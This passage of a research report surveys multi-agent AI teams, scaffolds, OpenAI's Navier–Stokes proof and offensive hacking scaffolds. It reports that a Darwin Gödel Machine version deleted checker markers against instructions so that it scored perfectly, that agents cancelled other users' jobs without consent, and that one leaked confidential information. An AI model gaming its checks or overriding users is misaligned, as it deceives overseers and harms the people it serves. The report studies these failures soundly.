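For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow to break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. OpenAI's agents proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

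OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company started on September 1 with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The company divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

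OpenAI's researchers steered the work throughout. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, or internal friction, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. They also replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through.

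The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. In total, the work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

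The proof also depended heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced a breakdown by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the outside force they used was not smooth. This proof came from a wider set of attempts, and OpenAI does not report solving any of the other Millennium problems.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. According to Scientific American and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, and he asked whether their private work in Codex had played a role. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its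 products helped improve its models.

### How much did the teams contribute?

The clearest benefit of a large team is speed. The table shows how long one agent would need to write the same number of output tokens without a break, assuming for illustration that it writes 100 per second.

| Project | Agents | Output tokens | Time taken | One agent at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 140 million | 2 weeks | 16 days |
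| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | 6 billion | 11 days | 1.9 years |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | About 2 billion | 28.7 hours | 8 months |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 130 billion | 88 hours | 41 years |

No single agent could have done that much work on Navier–Stokes in a useful time. The compiler case is less clear. One fast agent could have written as many tokens in about the same period, though it would also have had to wait for its tests to run. A single agent might also need fewer tokens, since it has no messages to write and no teammates' work to duplicate. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone on the SQLite task, but it graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

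Better models account for some of the success. Carlini had given the compiler task to each earlier model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. OpenAI described its internal model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes result can't show how a team of publicly available models would have done.

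Only Cursor's SQLite experiment isolates the effect of team design, because it kept the models and the time limit the same. It is good evidence that a badly organized team wastes much of its effort, but it doesn't show which of the many changes helped. Lin reports only one run for each design and combination of models. Cursor also chose a task on which the old design was already known to do badly, which makes a large improvement more likely. Anthropic's move to Prove2Me also suggests that organization matters, but it was not a controlled experiment.

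All four tasks also had unusually clear goals and reliable ways to check the work. Carlini's agents had test suites, and the Fermat teams had Lean. The SQLite agents never saw the final test, but they could compare their database's behaviour with a detailed manual. OpenAI's agents had an exact statement to prove, and Lean could check the finished proof. These conditions favour teams. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that communicated beat independent ones when they had plenty of compute and clear feedback, but could do worse without those conditions.

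Three of the four tasks also had existing solutions. The source code of SQLite and several C compilers is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, and Wiles's proof had been in print for three decades. Navier–Stokes is the only task on which a team did something nobody had done before, and it also used the most compute and the strongest model.

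## Why do agent teams fail?

Agent teams fail when an agent lacks information that a teammate has, when agents make conflicting decisions, and when each one leaves a problem for another to solve. Teams also make mistakes that a single agent could make. Putting one agent in charge of the whole result and writing down shared decisions fixed many failures in tests, but no remedy worked in every case.

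### A taxonomy of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a classification of failures that several later studies reuse or revise. The team collected traces, which are full records of what each agent wrote and did, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read 150 of them without preset categories and sorted the failures into 14 types. They refined the definitions until separate annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces.

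| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats finished steps or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information or ignores what another agent told it |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | The team stops too early, or a verifier approves faulty work |

In one trace, an agent had the information that a login needed a phone number as the username but didn't pass it to its supervisor, which kept trying other details and failed. In another, a team wrote a chess program, and its verifier checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

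Many of these failures don't require a team. The most common was repeating steps, which single agents also do. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input do require a team, but together they made up less than 3% of failures. Cemri and colleagues also had no matching traces from single agents, so it's unclear from these shares how many failures teamwork caused.

The researchers then tried to fix ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer role prompts raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new design, in which review continued until a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every problem, raised it to 40.6%, but the team still failed on most of the tasks. These percentages are consistent with solving 8, 11 and 13 of 32 tasks, so chance could explain much of the improvement.

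Work from 2026 suggests that the mix of failures depends heavily on the system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 types to more than 1,600 failed runs, in some of which an agent could consult a stronger model. The main errors were ignoring the other model's input, which had been rare in the original data, and checking work incorrectly. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in multi-agent systems, adds one group for weaknesses of individual agents and another for errors that spread from one agent to the next. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub belonged to types missing from the original taxonomy. But it also covers problems in building and maintaining agent software, not only in running it, and it acknowledges that the original taxonomy makes finer distinctions about coordination.

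### Duplicate designs and crowded files

Cursor's very large teams had problems that might go unnoticed in a team of three. One is what Lin calls "split-brain design", in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same concept in different ways. In the old team's SQLite run with Grok 4.5, the agents created three separate SQL packages. Cursor has a rule that no two branches may decide the same question, and it now also tells planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them.

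Planners that do know about each other can still disagree and keep reversing each other's changes. Software for merging edits can't settle a disagreement about design. The new design's shared documents are meant for these cases. Any code that depends on a decision cites the document that records it. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the citations show which code has to change.

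Workers also collide when they edit the same file. To resolve a collision properly, a worker would have to stop and learn what the other agent was trying to do. Instead, workers overwrote the other change or abandoned their own, so Cursor's new design has a neutral agent resolve collisions. Cursor had earlier tried locks, but agents sometimes failed while holding one or updated the shared file without taking one. Cursor found it more reliable to reject a change if another agent had edited the file in the meantime.

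Agents' edits often conflict in certain files because many agents add a little to them and none is responsible for keeping them small. In the old SQLite run, 1,173 agents worked on the busiest file, which had 7,771 conflicts. In the new run, the file with the most conflicts had 47. Workers can now flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks changes to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller ones.

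Agents can also be too careful with shared code. Lin found that they avoided changing core code even when it needed to change, and attributed this to habits learned from working in people's existing projects. Cursor now lets an agent make a focused change outside its own task and leave a comment explaining why. The compiler reports an error wherever other code depends on the old version, and each agent that hits the error can read the comment and update its part.

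### Copies that make the same choice

Agents that run the same model and have similar contexts tend to act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They all began sending requests rapidly, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

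*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of nine agents that chose between two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. If all nine agents choose A, only six jobs get done and B does nothing. Suppose instead that each agent independently chooses A with probability p, and let N be the number that do:

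expected jobs completed = E[min(N, 6)] + E[min(9 − N, 2)]

The best value of p is about 0.74, which gives an average of 7.40 jobs out of a possible eight. This works only if the agents choose independently. In the experiment, giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. For two of the models, giving all nine agents the same number led to markedly different group results, even though they chose each service at nearly the same overall rate.

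### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also fail even when every agent follows its instructions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined why teams made choices that were less safe than those of a single agent with the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

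These goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient.

The team had a project manager and eight coders, each with one module to write and no way to message the others. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The second task was a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models, so a model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

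Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. An agent that noticed a problem outside its own module might ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

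The researchers then tried different ways of organizing the team. The table shows the average improvement over the original team across the five models, and how much of the sepsis improvement the three behaviours statistically explain.

| Change | Sepsis gain, in points | Share explained | Recommender gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
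| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. The document barely affected testing, so it probably helped by making the coders more cautious in their own modules. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy.

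Group chat was much less consistent than its average suggests. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not reliably help either.

The explanation is less convincing for the recommender, where the three behaviours account for only 16% of the gap and even that could be due to chance. The sepsis figures also don't prove that more testing would have produced the same gains, because the researchers controlled how the team was organized but only observed whether its agents tested and fixed the program. All five models were Claude models.

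### Agents that serve different users

The agents in those teams all served the same user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead tested teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents shared a limited resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The table shows results, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, for teams whose agents could communicate.

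| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking in which one user had a special request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

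When researchers shared a token budget, many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also used tokens on jobs they didn't finish. Teams of every size did better with a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams even beat the coordinator.

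At the clinic, an urgent patient could get a same-day appointment only if an agent moved someone else's routine one. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. Lack of information usually wasn't the cause. In scenarios where the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases the team missed. Direct messages between agents didn't help either. In the runs available for comparison, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without them and 69.5% with them. Clearer instructions, such as a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%. That is higher than the coordinator's score, but the coordinator didn't receive the extra instructions.

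The personal assistants often acted before reading the messages they needed. For example, one user might ask for only a side dish, and another user's agent might place the group order before reading that message. In 94% to 99% of team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the user's request, but the request was in that agent's context only 47% to 67% of the time. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, while simply rerunning them fixed 45.5%.

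Agents that work for different organizations have the further difficulty that they often can't see one another's records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) identified 20 types of failure in more than 2,500 runs of this kind. Agents often didn't contact others unless the task named who had the missing document. One agent preparing an antitrust case reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although an agent it had never contacted had the file.

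Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Checks happened only when the system required them, for example by automatically comparing two results. The researchers recommend building such checks into the systems through which agents communicate. They also recommend judging each agent separately. In one negotiation, the two sides filed matching $24,000 settlements that passed all ten outcome checks, even though one agent had revealed confidential information. Automated tagging may have missed some failures, and the researchers make no claims about how common each type is.

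### Which failures will better models remove?

Mistakes such as repeating a finished step or running only a superficial test should become rarer as individual agents improve. Some coordination problems are already shrinking. When Anthropic had teams of 80 agents build a game, those running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both left most unmerged. Teams running newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by each working in their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents also shared files successfully.

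Anthropic also tested groups of four agents in which the shared facts favoured the wrong choice and the decisive facts were divided among the agents. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the information reduced accuracy even for the best model.

Better models may also need a scaffold with instructions for working together. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* found that larger models collaborated better in a cooperative cooking game when they had clear instructions. Without those instructions, the advantage of size did not hold.

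Other failures follow from how the work is divided. Even a very capable agent can't use a message that arrives after it has placed an order, or avoid duplicating a module it can't know about. Identical agents with identical information may also keep making the same choice. These problems call for changes to what each agent sees and when it can act.

It is less clear whether better models would fix diffusion of responsibility. A better model might notice more problems outside its own task, but developers also train agents to stay within their instructions, often for good reason. In the shared-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without those users' consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. More initiative can therefore improve the group's result while leaving some users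 worse off, and making models more capable doesn't settle which agent should have the authority to make that choice.

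## Do scaffold gains last as models improve?

On a given task, the gain from an elaborate scaffold often shrinks with each new model, because developers train models to do what the scaffold used to do. In tests of bug fixing and machine-learning engineering, frontier models now do about as well in very simple scaffolds as in complicated ones. But stronger models also take on larger jobs, where tools, extra agents and outside checks may still help. Developers have begun to train models to manage their own subagents, and programs can now improve a scaffold with little human help.

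### The case that training absorbs scaffolds

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest precedent, since models now learn in training what they once needed worked examples in the prompt to do.

Coding scaffolds may be going the same way. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and the SWE-bench website describes it as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". Yet according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent solves 97.0% of the Verified tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 96.4% at 10 cents per task. Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

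Vals AI also ran two models in commercial coding scaffolds:

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

The plain scaffold solved the most tasks with both models, but it cost more than twice as much as Claude Code or Codex. Those two may have scored lower only because they did less work. Just 45 of the benchmark's 500 tasks would take a person more than an hour, so the results provide little evidence about scaffolds for large projects.

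In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran a more careful test, adding parts to a scaffold one at a time while keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same. They used tasks from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions in which an agent can win a medal by scoring well against human entrants.

Letting the model edit files and run code itself, instead of having it write a complete program for the scaffold to run, had by far the largest effect. Once the model could do this, little else helped. Four strategies for choosing which earlier solution to build on differed by at most 2.7 percentile points on average, a gap that could be due to chance. Malena, a simpler design in which the model works in a single 24-hour session and the scaffold prompts it to continue whenever it stops, won medals more often than any of the four.

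Adding agents did not improve on Malena either. On 14 tasks with the model GLM 5.2, Malena's medal rate was 55.7%. It was 45.2% when the scaffold encouraged the use of subagents, 52.4% for three copies working in parallel and 33.3% when those copies could message each other. The three copies shared one machine, so these results don't show what a team could do with three times the hardware.

Malena also matched or beat four published scaffolds with every frontier model in the study. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, the MLEvolve scaffold did better than Malena on average, although the margins of error overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that training models as coding agents replaces much of the structure people used to build by hand, but that weaker models still benefit from that structure.

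### The case that scaffolds keep growing

Some parts of a scaffold can't move into a model's parameters. A model can learn when to run a test, but something outside the model still has to run it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) accept that better models make some coding scaffolds unnecessary, but argue that advanced tools, parallel work, external memory and separate checking will still be essential for harder tasks.

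A stronger model may also gain more from the same scaffold improvement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a crude coding scaffold with a better one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 20% to 50%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 19% to 59.5%. Starace also found that stronger models were not less sensitive to the scaffold overall. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now, but they say they can't tell from their data how scaffolds have improved over time.

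The growth of agent teams, up to about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, also suggests that better models make larger scaffolds worthwhile. The second Fermat run, however, fits both views, because the newer model did not need the first team's special platform but ran as 1,000 agents.

Both views could be right about different tasks. A fixed benchmark gets easier with each new model, while users move on to harder work. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. That is consistent with this explanation, because each new model raises more tasks above that success rate and brings others within reach.

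To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to run several generations of models in both a plain and an elaborate scaffold, with equal budgets, on tasks each model can barely do. If the elaborate scaffold's advantage shrinks even on those tasks, training is absorbing scaffolds faster than new uses for them appear. If the advantage holds or grows, scaffolds will remain a separate source of capability. Brilliantov and colleagues come closest to this test, but they gave weak and strong models the same tasks.

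### Training a model and its scaffold together

A developer can also train the model inside the scaffold. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times in the scaffold, and a test suite checks which attempts succeeded. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. Many of those actions are calls to the scaffold's tools, so the model learns to use those tools as well as to solve the task. The developer can then adjust the scaffold to suit the new model and train again.

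This can tie a model to one scaffold. A common training method gives each attempt an "advantage" that depends on how its reward r compares with the rewards of other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose four attempts in scaffold A all succeed (r = 1) and four in scaffold B all fail (r = 0). If the developer compares attempts only within each scaffold, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If the developer pools all eight, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A's attempts get +1 and B's get −1. The model now learns from the task, but it may partly learn habits that work only with A's tools.

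*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by training the small model Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four scaffolds. Success on SWE-bench Verified in those scaffolds rose by an average of 0.48 percentage points with separate comparisons and 0.77 with pooling, and even the larger gain could be due to chance. In a fifth scaffold, not used in training, success changed by −0.03 points with separate comparisons and +0.13 with pooling.

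The choice of scaffold made a much larger difference. Averaged over all versions of the model, the success rate was 9.3% in OpenHands and 2.1% in Aider. Changing the scaffold also had a far larger effect than training on how often the model searched, edited and ran tests. But the experiment used a very small model and a fixed set of recordings, so it can't show how well the same approach works for a frontier developer.

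One large model trained in varied scaffolds does seem to perform similarly across them. *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, reports that K3 scored 67.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent. But K3's training always kept its earlier reasoning in the context, so its output quality can become highly unstable if a scaffold removes that reasoning or a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session.

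Gundlach and colleagues speculate that training models and scaffolds together could concentrate the AI industry. A company that owns both can tune each to the other, which outside developers can't easily copy. A new Claude model might even work worse in their products than the old one did. Scaffolds may also help expensive models more than cheap ones, and may become expensive to design and run.

They acknowledge that the opposite could happen if good, inexpensive scaffolds let cheap models compete, and that their data doesn't show whether Anthropic already benefits from joint training. The mini-SWE-agent results are some evidence against this lock-in, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both solved more tasks with it than with their own developers' scaffolds, though at a higher cost.

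### Learned orchestration

Developers can also train a model to decide when to create subagents and what to give them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot did this for an earlier model. Only the orchestrator, which creates the subagents, learns during training. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and their reports are treated like any other tool output. If both learned at once, it would be hard to tell which was responsible for a good or bad answer.

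The training signal has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Without the first term, the orchestrator tends to end up doing everything itself. But that term alone would reward it for starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards only finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counts toward the reward.

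Moonshot also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write the answer. That is 54 steps in total, but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps. Dividing the same work into parts of 17, 17 and 18 steps would reduce the critical steps to 20. The orchestrator therefore learns to divide work evenly and gains nothing from extra subagents that don't shorten the longest part.

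The resulting swarm scored 79.0% on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, and a single agent scored 72.7%. On Moonshot's own set of tasks, which it designed to suit parallel work, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%. The swarm also reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster, and the time saved was greatest at the highest target score.

Much of the seemingly larger gain on BrowseComp is achievable without a swarm. The table adds results from Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K2.5* and the K3 announcement.

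| BrowseComp set-up | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no context management | 60.6% | 90.4% |
| One agent with context management | 74.9% | 91.2% |
| Swarm | 78.4% | No result |

The swarm beat a plain single agent by 17.8 points, but it beat a single agent with context management by only 3.5. Critical steps leave out most of the subagents' work, so the swarm may also have used far more compute. And because the swarm was trained, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from having subagents.

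Moonshot raised the swarm's limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps in K2.5 to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in K2.6, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). K3, working as a single agent with a million-token context window, then beat K2.5's swarm by 12 points on BrowseComp. Context management had added 14.3 points to K2.5's score but added less than one point to K3's. On this test, a better model made the scaffold's contribution nearly disappear, although K3's score also leaves little room for improvement.

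### Automated scaffold design

The Darwin Gödel Machine that Zhang and colleagues built is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark instead. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

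1. Choose an agent from an archive of all the working versions so far.
2. Have a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the log of a task the agent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the chosen agent make that change to its own code.
4. Test the new version on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

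An agent with score a and n working offspring is chosen with a probability proportional to:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that scores 50% gets a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that scores 20% and has no offspring gets about 0.05. Weak versions therefore still have a chance of being selected. This proved useful, because the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

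After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, while later versions could view selected lines and replace exact pieces of text. Later versions also retried when an attempt changed only test files, and used a model to choose the best of several solutions.

The improved scaffolds helped other models to very different degrees:

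| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

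On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the search more than doubled o3-mini's score but added only about one point for either Claude model. The search probably fixed problems with o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the smaller set of tasks that guided the search, so some of its apparent gain came from picking the version that happened to do best on those tasks. The 50% on SWE-bench may be inflated for the same reason.

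The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests, but Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the changes. The agent developed on SWE-bench also raised o3-mini's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, which suggests that most of its improvements were general.

They did catch the system gaming a different test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote an invented tool call and its result as plain text, and the researchers used the system to look for a fix. Their checker relied on markers that the scaffold recorded whenever the model used a real tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The invented tool calls continued, but the checker could no longer detect them. This happened even though the agents could not see the checking code, and gaming was more common when they could. Another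 version scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the test.

### How far is this AI improving AI?

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the software around a model but leaves the model's parameters fixed, which limits the gains it can achieve. OpenHands, a scaffold designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's search only matched human designers.

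Self-improvement also accounts for only part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the method removed:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (smaller set) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always change the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always change the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

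The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points with the full method, in which improved agents made further changes. It rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every change, so that nothing it built could help with later changes. The full method cost more than twice as much. There is some direct evidence that the agents got better at improving themselves. With the full method, 51% of new versions could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change.

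People also designed the search itself, and the agents could not change how it chose parents or managed the archive. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the improvements and has made gains in several domains.

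So far, training has raised scores on SWE-bench Verified much further than automated scaffold design. Two weeks of automated scaffold redesign raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 50% on a subset of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5 solves 97% of the full set with only a command line. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the scripts that train their own models, which would remove the limit of fixed parameters. They did not try this because of the computing it would require.

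## How do the same techniques raise offensive cyber capability?

Scaffolds help models break into computer systems for much the same reasons that they help with writing software or searching the web. In one experiment, a model that gave high-level orders to specialized programs reached important data or machines in 37 of 40 simulated networks, but in only 3 when it had to write every command itself. Progress in 2026 seems to come more from better models than from scaffolds, and better models also make better use of large token budgets. Most of the tests had no active defenders, so a high score does not mean that an agent could break into a well-defended organization.

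### Why hacking suits scaffolds

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw in a system's security, and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the system's owner did not intend. Taking over a network can mean doing this on one machine after another. One simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Over that many steps, errors compound and the agent's context fills up with scan results and dead ends, so summaries, notes and fresh subagents help, as they do in other long tasks.

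The steps also require different specialities. Someone good at finding mistakes in a website's code may know little about breaking encryption or company networks. A scaffold can give each kind of work to a subagent with its own instructions, reference material and tools.

Repeated attempts also help in hacking, because one success is enough and the attacker usually recognises it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that an attacker who gains access or extracts hidden information knows at once that the attempt worked. This makes the verifier close to perfect, so accuracy can rise as fast as coverage. The researchers add that the profits from cybercrime can justify spending a lot on computation.

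These advantages have limits. An attacker can easily retry an attack on a target they can reset or copy, such as a program on their own computer, but a live system may lock an account after several failures or block the attacker, so the first attempt may be the only one. A working exploit is easy to recognise, but a suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless, so an agent that reports flaws without exploiting them can still produce many false alarms.

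### A planner and its specialists

Early hacking scaffolds were small. The agent in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) had 91 lines of code and ran GPT-4 in a ReAct loop. It exploited 87% of 15 real flaws when given a public description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions, so it was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tried to overcome this weakness with a team of agents. A planner explored a website and decided what to look for and where. A manager then chose among six specialists and passed on information from earlier runs. The test used sandboxed copies of web software with 14 real flaws, all made public after GPT-4's training data ended. The main baseline was the earlier single agent, without descriptions of the flaws.

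Each system made five attempts per flaw. Zhu and colleagues report most of the comparisons as ratios, so the figures marked "about" are calculated from those ratios.

| System, all with GPT-4 | Success per attempt | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| Team with a generalist in place of the specialists | About 9% | About 21% |
| Team without reference documents | About 9% | About 34% |
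| Specialists called at random, with no planner | About 1% | About 7% |
| Single agent | About 4% | About 21% |

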